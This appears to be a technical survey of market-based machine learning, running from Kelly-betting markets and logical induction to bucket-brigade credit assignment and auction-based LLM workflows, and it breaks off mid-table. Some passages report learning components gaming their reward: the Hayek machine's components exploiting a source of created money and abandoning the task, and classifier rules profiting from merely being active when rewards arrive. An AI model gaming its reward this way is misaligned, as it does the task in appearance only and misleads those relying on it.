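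Traders have good reason to defer to the price. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention an online forecasting contest in which the plain average of the forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants. A trader can learn its own λ by treating itself and the market as two experts and shifting weight to whichever has forecast better. If it starts with equal weights, it can never lose more than half its wealth, because the half that follows the market places no bets.

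When all traders use the same λ, the price is still the wealth-weighted average, but wealth changes more slowly:

new w_i = w_i × (1 − λ + λ p_i/m)

With λ at 0.5, A's share after the first "yes" would be 0.583 instead of 0.667. A trader also loses at most a fraction λ of its wealth in a round, even if it assigned zero probability to the outcome that occurred. A full Kelly trader that made the same mistake would lose all its wealth and could never bet again.

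Two other lines of work arrive at this formula. Barbu and Lay (2011), in *An Introduction to Artificial Prediction Markets for Classification*, let each classifier spend a fixed fraction of its budget and divide the money among the classes in proportion to its probabilities, whatever the prices are. This has the same effect as Kelly betting, because holding one contract on every class is equivalent to holding cash. It also lets the program calculate the price directly instead of searching for it. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, is the special case in which all budgets are equal and never change.

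The other is a learning algorithm with no market in it. *Soft-Bayes* (Orseau, Lattimore and Legg, 2019) uses the same update to compete with the best fixed mixture of experts under log loss. With a suitable λ, the regret against that mixture is at most 2√(TN ln N) + ln N for N experts. For two experts and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 236, well below the regret of 1,050 from full Kelly betting in the example. The required λ is about 0.006, and learning this slowly raises the bound on the regret against the best single expert, ln(1/w_i)/λ, from 0.69 to about 118.

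The simulations by Kets and colleagues are consistent with this. With λ at 0.01, both traders kept some of their wealth, and the average price was 0.6. As λ increased, the trader who believed 0.3 lost their wealth and the price moved towards 0.8. But if the true probability lies outside the range of the traders' beliefs, no fraction brings the price to it. Kets and colleagues prove that with two traders, the one whose belief is nearer the truth ends up with all the wealth, and the price can't move beyond that trader's belief.

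*Far from the madding crowd* (Bottazzi and Giachini, 2019) shows that with fractional Kelly traders, prices generally do not converge to the true probability, even on average. But if more than one trader survives, the average price is closer to the true probability than any single trader's belief, as measured by information loss. Individual prices may still be noisy. In a simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues with λ at 0.2, the price kept fluctuating after the observed frequency had settled, and it resembled a frequency that gives older rounds less weight. This weighting is a drawback if the data are stable, but it could help a learner whose data change over time.

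### Utility functions and opinion pools

A trader makes Kelly bets if its utility, the value it places on an amount of wealth, is the logarithm of that amount. *Machine Learning Markets* (Storkey, 2011) examines the price under other utility functions. The resulting prices correspond to standard ways of pooling opinions, including the linear pool, which is a weighted average of probabilities, and the logarithmic pool, which is a weighted geometric mean rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

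When traders have logarithmic utility, the market price is the linear pool of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. When they have exponential utility, −exp(−W) for wealth W, the price is a logarithmic pool. For a yes-or-no event, a trader with exponential utility takes a position equal to the log odds of its belief, ln(p/(1 − p)), minus the log odds of the price. The positions sum to zero when the log odds of the price equal the average of the traders' log odds. A nearly certain trader has extreme log odds, and its position is not limited by a budget, so it strongly affects the price.

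An exponential trader's wealth does not affect its decisions, so a market of such traders cannot learn by moving money to its better components. For the same reason, every trader counts equally, and a component that enters the market twice gets twice the weight.

Between these pools lie the isoelastic utilities, which Storkey, Millin and Geras (2012), in *Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets*, use for combining classifiers. They have the form

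U(W) = (W^(1−ρ) − 1) / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is a positive number that measures aversion to risk. The logarithm is the limiting case at ρ = 1. If all traders have the same ρ, the price of outcome k is

m_k = [Σ_i V_i P_i(k)^(1/ρ)]^ρ

where P_i(k) is trader i's probability for k, and V_i is its wealth adjusted for how closely it agrees with the market. When ρ is above 1, the formula compresses the probabilities, averages them and then reverses the compression, which favours outcomes that all the traders consider possible. As ρ grows, the result approaches a logarithmic pool weighted by wealth. Storkey and colleagues also mix traders with different values of ρ, and in their benchmark experiments such markets generally gave better probabilities than logarithmic traders did.

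The next table shows the prices for two equally rich traders who give an event 0.99 and 0.5.

| Utility of both traders | Price |
|---|---|
| Linear, no debt allowed | 0.50 |
| Isoelastic, ρ = 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Logarithmic (ρ = 1) | 0.745 |
| Isoelastic, ρ = 2 | 0.82 |
| Exponential | 0.91 |

A trader with linear utility cares only about expected wealth, so it stakes everything it has whenever the price differs from its belief. At price m, a unit of wealth buys 1/m contracts for the event or 1/(1 − m) against it, so the orders balance when the share of wealth held by traders whose beliefs are above m equals m. Storkey instead gives the price as the wealth-weighted median of the beliefs, which is right only if the price is 0.5. If beliefs are spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, the median and the mean are both 0.8, but the price is 0.71. Kets and colleagues likewise describe the risk-neutral price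 as a quantile of the beliefs that can be far from their average.

For isoelastic traders, wealth still follows Bayes' rule, but with an "effective belief" in place of the trader's own. This effective belief combines the trader's belief with the price, and is proportional to P_i(k)^(1/ρ) × m_k^(1−1/ρ). A cautious isoelastic trader therefore closely resembles a fractional Kelly trader, except that it averages the two probabilities geometrically rather than arithmetically.

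These are the prices when all orders clear at once. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) studies traders who trade repeatedly with an automated market maker. With exponential utilities, the price converges to the geometric mean of the traders' beliefs, whatever the order of the trades. With isoelastic utilities, the order can affect the final price, but the effect becomes negligible as the number of traders grows.

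### Trading as optimisation

The two pools also solve two optimisation problems. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ_k p_k ln(p_k/q_k)

is the extra log loss that a forecaster expects from using q when p is correct. The linear pool is the q that minimises Σ w_i D(P_i‖q), the average extra loss as each trader would judge it by its own belief. The logarithmic pool minimises Σ w_i D(q‖P_i), with the divergence taken in the other direction, as Hu and Storkey (2014), in *Multi-period Trading Prediction Markets with Connections to Machine Learning*, point out. A trader that gives an outcome zero probability makes this second sum infinite unless q does the same, so in a logarithmic pool any trader with positive weight can veto an outcome.

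Storkey and colleagues instead use a divergence to find the equilibrium. They compare the prices with the amounts that traders want to spend on each outcome and raise the price wherever spending is too high. The divergence between the two is zero only at equilibrium, which their experiments reached in 5 to 15 iterations. A divergence of zero means that the market has cleared, but it doesn't measure how good the forecast is.

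Hu and Storkey show that trading can itself be the optimisation procedure. Their traders minimise a risk measure, which expresses a portfolio's risk as an amount of money and falls by 1 for each unit of cash added. A trader buying from a market maker chooses the purchase that most reduces its own risk after paying for it. The payment equals the rise in the market maker's cost function, so the purchase also reduces the sum of all the traders' risks plus that cost function. By each pursuing their own goal, the traders together minimise this sum step by step.

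*Interpreting prediction markets* (Frongillo, Della Penna and Reid, 2012) considers traders who arrive one at a time, with beliefs and wealth drawn at random from fixed distributions. It proves that if these traders use Kelly betting, the price follows stochastic mirror descent. Gradient descent lowers a function by repeatedly stepping against its slope. The stochastic version estimates the slope from one random sample at a time, and mirror descent takes the step in a transformed set of coordinates. In the market, each trader is a sample, the trader's order is the step, and the coordinates are the numbers of contracts sold, which the cost function converts into prices.

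In an LMSR market with price m = 0.5, a trader with wealth W = 1 and belief p = 0.8 places a Kelly order of W(p − m)/(m(1 − m)) = 1.2 contracts. This order moves the price to 0.53 if the liquidity parameter b is 10, and to 0.77 if b is 1. If wealth and belief are independent, the function that these price moves reduce is the average wealth times D(p̄‖m), where p̄ is the traders' mean belief, so the price drifts towards p̄. The proof assumes no slippage, meaning that the trader pays the opening price for the whole order.

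Since the steps don't shrink, the price never settles. In a simulation of 2,000 trades with b at 10, the price was far from the mean belief after almost every trade, while the running average of past prices stayed close to that mean. Frongillo and colleagues also drew beliefs from a survey about a US election. For a state where opinions varied widely, the average price was much more reliable than the latest price when b was 1, but with b at 10 the latest price was better early in trading. A learner that uses only the last price may thus be recording mostly the last trader's opinion. Increasing b in proportion to the square root of the number of trades should help the price settle, as a shrinking learning rate does in gradient descent.

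### Posterior or budget-weighted average

Mirror descent within a market takes place before the outcome and moves the price towards an average of what the traders already believe. Bayesian updating across markets is a different kind of learning, which uses outcomes to change the weights in that average. Until some bets have paid out, the weights reflect only the designer's initial division of the money.

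The price is a true posterior prediction when all traders make full Kelly bets, their initial wealth is a reasonable prior, each bet pays out before the next round, and no money enters or leaves except through the bets. It must also make sense to suppose that one of the traders is right. Storkey and colleagues stress this last condition and offer an alternative for when it fails, in which each trader divides its wealth equally among all the training examples and bets on them simultaneously. Each trader's total return becomes its new wealth, and repeating this process is the standard procedure for fitting the weights of a mixture. For the traders at 0.3 and 0.8, if 60% of the examples are "yes", wealth settles at 40% and 60%, and the price at 0.6.

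If some traders don't use Kelly betting, wealth is a less reliable guide to accuracy. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that a Kelly bettor comes to dominate any non-Kelly bettor whose log loss is the same or worse, but even a non-Kelly bettor with better forecasts may lose its money. For example, a trader that correctly gives an event a probability of 0.6 and stakes all its wealth at a price of 0.5 each round has a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten rounds.

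Even when every condition holds, the price is a posterior over which trader is right, so it doesn't combine everything the traders know. Suppose two traders start from a probability of 0.5, and each sees an independent piece of evidence that raises its belief to 0.8. Someone who had seen both pieces would multiply the odds, 4 × 4 = 16, and arrive at 0.94. The Kelly market's price is 0.8 however the wealth is divided, because a weighted average can't exceed the highest belief. To reach 0.94, each trader would have to infer from the price what the other had seen, and the Kelly model assumes they don't.

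## What can a market whose traders are computer programs guarantee?

A full Kelly trader needs its own probability for the event and learns nothing from the price. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a market whose traders have neither restriction. They are computer programs that read the prices and look for mistakes in them. The market sets its prices so that no fast program can make unlimited money at limited risk, and many guarantees about its forecasts follow from this condition.

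The market deals with uncertainty about mathematics. A person may know how to compute the 87,653rd digit of π without knowing whether it is a 7. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, and a true claim about a digit follows from the basic facts of arithmetic. If the digit is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2.

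### Sentences, traders and exploitation

The market trades sentences of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and its price serves as a probability. A separate program called the deductive process publishes theorems. For example, by day n it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

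On day n, each trader outputs formulas for how many shares to buy or sell, given the prices up to and including that day's. It must produce them in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The formulas must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in a price changes the order only slightly. One such trader compares the price of a sentence φ with that of its double negation, "not not φ", without using what φ is about. If φ is cheaper by 10 cents, the trader buys 0.1 shares of φ and sells 0.1 shares of "not not φ".

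Some sentences have neither a proof nor a disproof, so their shares never pay out. The definition of exploitation therefore uses the value of a trader's holdings in every plausible world. A plausible world is any assignment of true and false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, are bounded below but not above.

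Suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents and a trader buys one every day. Until the sentence is proved, the trader risks 50 cents a day. Afterwards it gains 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved. Suppose it spends 5 dollars on 10 shares of φ at 20 cents each and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents each. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, these shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world, even if neither φ nor ψ is ever proved on its own.

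A market that no polynomial-time trader exploits is called a logical inductor.

### Finding the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm has four steps.

1. It lists all polynomial-time traders by pairing every program with every polynomial and cutting the program off when it exceeds that many steps. Trader k enters the market on day k, so only finitely many trade on any day.
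2. It makes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget b, and scales down any order that could push the copy's losses past b in a plausible world.
3. It adds all the copies' orders together, with a weight of 2^(−k−b) on each copy. The result is a single trader, the trading firm.
4. It looks for prices at which the firm can make almost no money.

The weights in the third step limit the firm's total loss to 2 dollars. If some trader exploits the market, one of its budgeted copies does too. The firm receives a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains and loses at most 2 dollars on the rest, so it also exploits the market. The algorithm therefore only has to prevent the firm from exploiting the market.

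The fourth step is difficult because the firm's orders depend on the prices that the algorithm is trying to choose. One rule adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, subtracts the number it would sell, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Because the orders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only sentences that cost 1 dollar and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it can't profit in any world. The algorithm tries lists of rational prices until it finds one that limits the firm's gain on day n to 2^(−n) dollars. Over all days, these gains add up to less than 1 dollar.

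### Comparison with a regret bound

These figures also imply an explicit limit for each trader. The firm gains less than 1 dollar and the other copies lose at most 2, so the copy of trader k with budget b always gains less than

3 × 2^(k+b)

dollars. Like the bound for the Kelly market, this limit depends on the component's initial weight and doesn't grow with time. But it is enormous. If the list runs through programs in order of length, even a 20-bit program is about a million places down, and its limit is roughly 2 to the power of a million.

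A regret bound limits the learner's losses, while the logical induction criterion limits the profits of programs that can see the learner's current forecast and bet against it. The criterion ensures accuracy indirectly, because any error that a fast program could keep finding would earn it unlimited profit.

Such a market can guarantee, for example, that the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below p − ε and rising above p + ε, a trader could buy one share at the low price, sell it at the high one, and make at least 2ε each time. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability and are 1 for every theorem and 0 for every disprovable sentence.

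Convergence alone is easy to achieve, since a program could price everything at 0 and change a price to 1 when a proof appears. A logical inductor also learns patterns before the proofs arrive. If a polynomial-time program writes out a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, the price of φ_n on day n tends to 1, however long the proofs are. For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Each claim "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program, though the run may take far more than n days. The market's probability for the nth claim on day n still tends to 1, because otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy underpriced claims, wait for the proofs and collect the difference.

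If the truth values of a series of statements look random to fast programs, the statements' prices approach the fraction that are true. For example, if certain remote digits of π are hard for fast programs to predict, the price of a contract that pays $1 if such a digit is a 7 approaches 10 cents.

### A sentence about its own price

A language that can describe computer programs can describe the market, so it contains a sentence χ that is true exactly when χ's own price on day n is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, a share of χ is worth a dollar and traders should buy, but otherwise it is worthless and they should sell. A trader that switches abruptly from buying one share to selling one share at 50 cents leaves the market with no stable price.

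The continuity requirement rules this trader out. A permitted trader might order 100 × (0.5 − m) shares at price m. It buys one share at 49 cents and sells one at 51. At 50 cents it doesn't trade, so the price can settle there.

Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sequence of sentences in which the nth is true exactly when its own price on day n is below a threshold p, for any p between 0 and 1. They prove that the nth sentence's price on day n tends to p as n grows. If the threshold is 80 cents, the price gets so close to 80 cents that no polynomial-time trader can reliably tell whether it is above or below. The fraction of these sentences that turn out true also keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80%.

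A slower program with time to compute the day's price in advance would know whether χ was true and could profit every day. The market is therefore safe only from traders that run faster than its own algorithm. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) sets out the general problem. For every program that outputs exact orders, there is a computable series of prices on which all its bets lose, but for every computable series of prices that never stops moving, some program profits at every step.

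### Hypotheses that bid for decisions

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach from beliefs to choices. In each round an agent picks one of several options, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It doesn't find out what rewards the other options would have given. The agent uses a list of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward.

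A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions. In the long run, its average estimate must not exceed its average reward. It must also have grounds for rejecting any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, which means following that hypothesis's recommendations infinitely often and finding that the running total of rewards minus promises in these tests falls without limit. The first condition prevents the agent from avoiding the tests by inflating its estimates.

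Suppose one option in each round pays a distant binary digit of π and the other pays a known amount x. One hypothesis recommends the known amount, promises x, and always delivers it. Another recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 1/2, which it delivers on average if the digits are unpredictable. The agent has no grounds for rejecting either hypothesis, so its estimate must eventually reach the larger of x and 1/2. It must then earn that much, which means taking the digit when x is below 1/2 and the known amount when x is above 1/2.

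Oesterheld and colleagues build an agent that runs an auction among hypotheses. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its total wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, for instance 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n.

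A hypothesis that overpromises loses wealth. Suppose one promises 0.9, delivers 0.5 and starts with a wealth of 2. Ignoring the allowance, it loses 0.4 in each of its first three wins, which leaves it with 0.8. It bids all 0.8, wins again and drops to 0.5. A rival with enough wealth that promises 0.6 and delivers it can now outbid it. The allowance slowly restores the overpromiser's wealth, and it wins another test when it can bid more than 0.6. These tests never stop, but they become rarer. If the overpromiser is first on the list, the wait between tests is about 105 rounds near round 1,000 and about 105,000 rounds near round 1,000,000.

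No hypothesis's wealth can fall below zero, so the agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance. With the allowance above, the total allowance is about 16 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.0016 per round. But new hypotheses may go untested for a very long time. If the winning bid stays at 0.5, the fifth hypothesis on the list needs about 150,000 rounds to accumulate enough wealth to outbid it, and the tenth needs about 3 × 10²¹.

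The criterion deliberately doesn't use regret. In one problem that Oesterheld and colleagues discuss, the first option gives a reward of 1/2, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program picks the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that always picks the first option has a regret of 1/2 per round, and no deterministic series of choices gets regret below 1/4 per round. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 1/2, which is the most it can receive.

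Choosing at random can remove the regret, but minimising regret may then reduce the reward. Suppose an agent picks the first of two options with probability p. The first option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second always pays p/4 more. Always picking the first earns 3/4 with a regret of 1/4, while always picking the second earns 1/4 with no regret. Decision theorists disagree about what is rational in problems like this, so the example is not a decisive objection to minimising regret.

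### Speed and practical use

A logical inductor's prices converge, but no program can calculate how long to wait before each theorem's price is sure to stay near 1. With such a program, one could decide whether any sentence has a proof by searching for a proof while watching the price, since a low price after the waiting time would show that no proof exists. Logicians have shown that no program can decide this for every sentence of arithmetic. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no usable estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task.

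The auction takes less computation. It runs longer than its hypotheses only by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent needs some extra time when its list contains every hypothesis that runs within a given time limit. If the agent ran within the same limit, one hypothesis could simulate it, always recommend an option other than the one the agent chooses, and promise a reward of 1, so the agent would never test that hypothesis. Their agent is also myopic.

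Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical and suggest a smaller version for a limited subject, which would use simple traders and find approximately stable prices by gradient descent. They leave open whether it would work. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a possible use of logical induction in programs that cooperate only if they can prove a required statement within a fixed budget. These programs treat all unproved statements alike, whereas a logical inductor would give each one a probability.

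Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh interpret both theories as precise versions of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect the available information. They propose a "wide market" in which programs trade separate parts of a problem's state, so that no trader has to value the whole state. Their design assumes a procedure for computing equilibrium prices, but computing them is often intractable. They also leave open how to express standard learning problems in this form.

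## How can an internal auction assign credit for a sequence of actions?

In the auction designed by Oesterheld and colleagues, each winner collects the reward for its own decision, but many tasks give a reward only at the end. A robot may take fifty steps before it reaches its charger, and the learner must then work out which of those steps deserve credit. An auction for the right to act can assign that credit by having each winner pay the previous one.

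### The bucket brigade

John Holland published the first scheme of this kind, the bucket brigade, in 1985 as the learning method for his rule-based classifier systems. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber describe how it works in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*. Each rule has a condition, a message it can post, and a strength that serves as its wealth. Rules whose conditions match a message on the shared list bid an amount based on their strength. The highest bidders post their messages, and their payments go to the rules whose earlier messages triggered them. Some messages cause an action in the outside world, such as moving a robot one step. Any reward goes to the rules active at that moment. The system replaces bankrupt rules with new ones.

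Suppose components A, B and C must act in that order to earn 20 from the environment, which is paid to C. Each component starts with a wealth of 100 and always bids a tenth of its wealth. In the first episode, A pays 10 to the system because no component acted before it. B pays 10 to A, and C pays 10 to B, so A and B still have 100 each. C has paid 10 and received 20, which leaves it with 110. In the second episode, C bids 11, and B makes a profit of 1. In the third, B bids 10.1, and A makes its first profit, of 0.1.

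| Wealth after episode | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| 2 | 100 | 101 | 119 |
| 3 | 100.1 | 102.8 | 127.1 |
| 10 | 107.0 | 126.4 | 165.1 |
| 30 | 158.9 | 181.6 | 195.8 |
| 50 | 188.8 | 196.6 | 199.5 |

The reward moves back one step per episode, and all three bids approach 20. This is the correct value of every state in the chain, because each one leads reliably to a reward of 20. Once the bids reach 20, each component pays 20 and receives 20, so none makes a profit.

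The same payments weed out bad actions. Suppose a fourth component, D, competes with B for the second step but leads to a dead end. D starts with 120, so it bids 12 and beats B. It pays 12 to A and gets nothing back. In the next episode it bids 10.8, wins and again gets nothing. Its bid then falls to 9.72, and B takes over. This happens without any signal identifying which of the three steps went wrong. A gains a little because D overpays for the state A produced.

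### Loopholes in Holland's economy

Baum and Durdanovic (2000) write in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* that classifier systems failed in practice to chain rules together to solve interesting problems, partly because ownership was unclear. Many rules are active at once in Holland's system, and they usually share any reward. If one rule moves a robot to its goal while another does nothing useful, the second still gets its share. A rule can therefore make money by being active whenever a reward is due, even if its action does harm.

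Holland's system also did not conserve money. Kwee and colleagues note that money could appear from nothing, which may cause inflation. During inflation, a high bid no longer shows that a state is valuable.

Wilson's *Bid Competition and Specificity Reconsidered* found in experiments with a simplified classifier system that competition between bids did not improve performance. A later system, ZCS, changed the payment rule. Bull's *On using ZCS in a Simulated Continuous Double-Auction Market* describes the new rule as very similar to Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the future reward from taking each action in each state.

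In 1987, Jürgen Schmidhuber added conservation of money to these auctions. In his learning systems, called PSALMs, the components set their own bids, and the total amount of money changed only through outside rewards and consumption. He applied the same principle to neural networks in 1989 with the "neural bucket brigade", in which the money is the weight of the connections between units. When a unit is active, its outgoing connections to other active units transfer some of their weight to its incoming connections. Outside rewards add weight to the connections that lead into active output units. Even though money was conserved, components in the most developed PSALM could still steal it from one another and use it in ways that did not help the system, as Kwee and colleagues point out.

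### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum added property rights. His Hayek machine follows three principles: everything has an owner, every trade is voluntary, and whatever one component pays, another receives. To give everything an owner, the machine auctions the entire world to one component at a time. Only the owner may act, collect a reward or sell. It may refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. If the existing components make only profitable trades, a newcomer can profit only by increasing the total reward that the system receives. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, Baum reports that the market price comes to estimate the future reward from using a component.

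In the version that Baum and Durdanovic tested, each component is a small computer program. It simulates its own actions, calculates a value for the state they would lead to, and bids that value or its entire wealth, whichever is less. Wealth therefore only caps the bid, whereas in Holland's system it determined the bid. A rich component creates mutated copies of itself, gives them starting capital and takes a share of their profits, typically a tenth. Each component also pays a small tax on the computation it uses, and the system removes components whose wealth falls below their starting capital.

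The main test was a puzzle called Blocks World, in which the program has to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving other blocks, one at a time, among three stacks. It gets a reward only if the copy is right when it declares that it has finished. After about a week of training, the best run solved almost 90% of puzzles with 200 blocks in the target stack. Hundreds of components acted in turn on each puzzle. Some cleared away wrong blocks, about a thousand specialised in adding correct ones, and a few declared the puzzle finished. Their bids rose with the number of blocks already in place, so the component that made the most progress usually won.

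This result depended on a function, supplied by the designers, that counts the correct blocks. Without it, the system reached stacks of about 50 blocks. The system could discover the exact function only after the designers added a random choice instruction to its language, and it then took a week to solve 20-block puzzles consistently. The other learning methods they tried solved at most eight-block puzzles, even with the counting function. Baum (1999), in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, had earlier reported a version that solved puzzles of any size, but that version received simple features and rewards for partial progress.

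The designers also tested what happened when they broke their own rules. When they allowed money to be created, the components learned to exploit the source of money and stopped solving puzzles. When taxes drained money too fast, the economy collapsed into nearly random components. In another test, they chose the winner at random with probabilities proportional to the bids, as some classifier systems do. The owner could then lose the world even if it outbid the others, and the system never got beyond six blocks. These tests support the case for property rights and conservation more directly than the 200-block result does, because the rest of the system stayed the same.

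A component also survives only if the next winner usually bids more than it did, unless it collects a reward itself. A human programmer would naturally give urgent rules high bids, but a rule that bids 50 goes broke if the next component pays only 20 for the resulting state, even if the rule's action was right. Some programs that a person could write in the system's language therefore cannot survive in the market.

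Kwee and colleagues had trouble reproducing the results when they rebuilt Hayek4, a later version. When they installed by hand five rules that Baum and Durdanovic had published as a complete solution, the rules worked and reached stacks of 30 within 1,000 puzzles. But when the system had to find its own rules, it usually stalled at stacks of five. This was partly because new components entered with bids just above the highest existing one, so they always won and disrupted solutions that already worked. The rebuilt system did learn a small maze in which two positions looked the same but required different moves. It used one bit of memory to tell them apart and ended with eight components, all bidding close to the reward of 100.

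### Truthful bids and clones

None of these systems came with a proof that self-interested bidding leads to the best sequence of actions. Chang and colleagues supplied one in 2020 for an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. They use the standard reinforcement learning framework, in which an action in a state s yields a reward r and leads to a new state s′. Each component i must learn Q(s, i), the expected total reward if it acts in state s and the best available component acts at every later step. If each component bids its Q(s, i), the highest bidder is always the best one to act.

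The winner i of the auction at state s earns

U_i = r(s, i) + γ max_k b_k(s′) − max_{j≠i} b_j(s)

The first two terms are the component's revenue, the reward plus the highest bid for the state it produces. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later payments. The last term is the price, the highest bid from any other component. A component's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. If its revenue would be 9 and its best rival bids 6, any bid above 6 gives it the same profit of 3. If the rival bids 11, the component could win only by accepting a loss of 2. Bidding exactly 9 is therefore never worse than any other bid.

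The argument works backward from the end of the task, because a component's revenue depends on later bids. At the last step, the revenue is the reward, so the truthful bid equals Q, the value of acting there. At the step before, the later bids are truthful, so the truthful bid is again Q, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. Chang and colleagues prove that bidding Q everywhere is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no component gains by changing its bid while the others keep theirs. If the task has a fixed maximum length, it is also the only equilibrium left after repeatedly discarding strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

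However, the payments don't balance. Suppose C is sure to reach a reward of 20 at the last step, while a rival reaches it only half the time and bids 10. C bids 20 and pays 10, but B, which sold the state, is supposed to receive C's full bid, so someone has to supply the other 10. C could also bid 1,000 and still pay 10, and B would then receive 1,000 for a state worth 20. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. If the auctioneer gave B only the 10 that C pays, B would value the state at half its worth and might lose the previous auction to a component that leads to a worse state.

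Their solution gives every component at least one clone that can perform the same action. C's clone also bids 20, so C pays 20 and B receives 20. The highest and second-highest bids are then equal at every step, so no money is added or lost between components, and the price of each state equals its optimal value.

The theorem shows that this equilibrium exists, but not that learning will reach it. In an example from Chang and colleagues, two components value a state at 1 and 2, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing, while the second would have to pay 100 to win. Neither can gain by changing its bid, so the component with the lower valuation acts. This remains an equilibrium if each component has a clone that also bids 0. Clones still help during learning, because bids vary and a component that bids carelessly will do worse against a rival with a similar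 valuation.

In the experiments, a neural network set each component's bids. One test was a chain of six states with a reward of 0.8 at the far end. Without clones, bids fell close to zero in both versions that conserved money (the bucket brigade and a second-price auction in which the seller receives only what the buyer pays). When the seller received the buyer's full bid, bubbles formed with or without clones, and the component that moved away from the goal outbid the one that moved towards it. With clones, the second-price auction that conserved money learned fastest. In a test with two rooms, the auction adapted to a changed goal faster than a single controller choosing among the same ready-made skills. Fewer of its network weights changed, which suggests that it could adjust only the affected parts.

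### A step with a single buyer

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, a Google DeepMind paper of October 2026, emphasises an economic drawback of clones. A component that always pays exactly what a state is worth to it makes no profit. If different companies own the components, they have no reason to enter such a market, and even less reason to copy their own product. This objection is weaker inside a single program, where the designer can copy any component at will, but a component with zero profit still can't pay a tax or cover losses from bad luck.

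At the opposite extreme, a step may have only one possible buyer. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* tests this with a simulated translation network, in which each component translates between one pair of languages at its own cost. The cheapest route is often indirect. Going from French to English costs 50 cents directly but only 2 cents through Spanish. With one component per link, many steps had a single serious bidder, and all three kinds of auction failed:

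- In an ordinary second-price auction, the lone buyer bid truthfully but paid nothing. The operator had to pay the seller from its own pocket, at a cost of $0.88 for the Spanish text.
- When the seller received only what the buyer paid, it received nothing.
- In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the lone buyer learned to bid almost nothing.

In the last two cases, the sellers could not cover their costs and went bankrupt. Each bankruptcy removed a buyer from an earlier step, leaving that step with a single buyer too, and the failure spread backwards until the whole network stopped working. Adding competitors with slightly different costs raised the bids, and the market then found the cheapest route from French to Korean, at 4 cents, without a subsidy.

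The designers therefore chose a first-price auction with competing but unequal components. Truthful bidding is no longer optimal, because a winner that pays its full valuation earns nothing. Each component instead bids a fraction of its valuation, which economists call bid shading. If a state is worth 20 to one component and at most 15 to any other, the first can win by bidding slightly more than 15 and keep almost 5.

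Shading accumulates along a chain because each component's valuation depends on the next component's bid. If each action in the three-step task costs 4, completing the task for its reward of 20 is worth 8 overall. When every component bids 90% of its valuation, C values its turn at 16 and bids 14.4, B values its turn at 10.4 and bids 9.36, and A values its turn at 5.36, so all three take part. If they bid only half, C bids 8 and B bids 2. A would then spend 4 on an action that brings in 2, so it stays out and nobody earns the 8. An analysis by Trivedi and colleagues, which the DeepMind paper cites, found that first-price markets of this kind still produce high total value when competition is strong enough.

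How the components learn to shade their bids also matters. With two competitors per link, two of the four learning methods failed to keep the network running. One of those two drew its bids at random around the estimated winning level, so it lost about half of the auctions it should have won. With four competitors per link, all four methods succeeded.

### Asking language models for their bids

The theory assumes that components know, or can learn, what an action is worth to them. If the components are language models, the simplest way to find out is to ask them. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to estimate their chance of fixing a software bug in one attempt and the number of tokens (units of text) the attempt would use. They compared these estimates with actual runs on 93 bugs, then simulated an auction with bids calculated from the estimates.

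| Model | Stated chance | Actual success | Estimated tokens | Actual tokens | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
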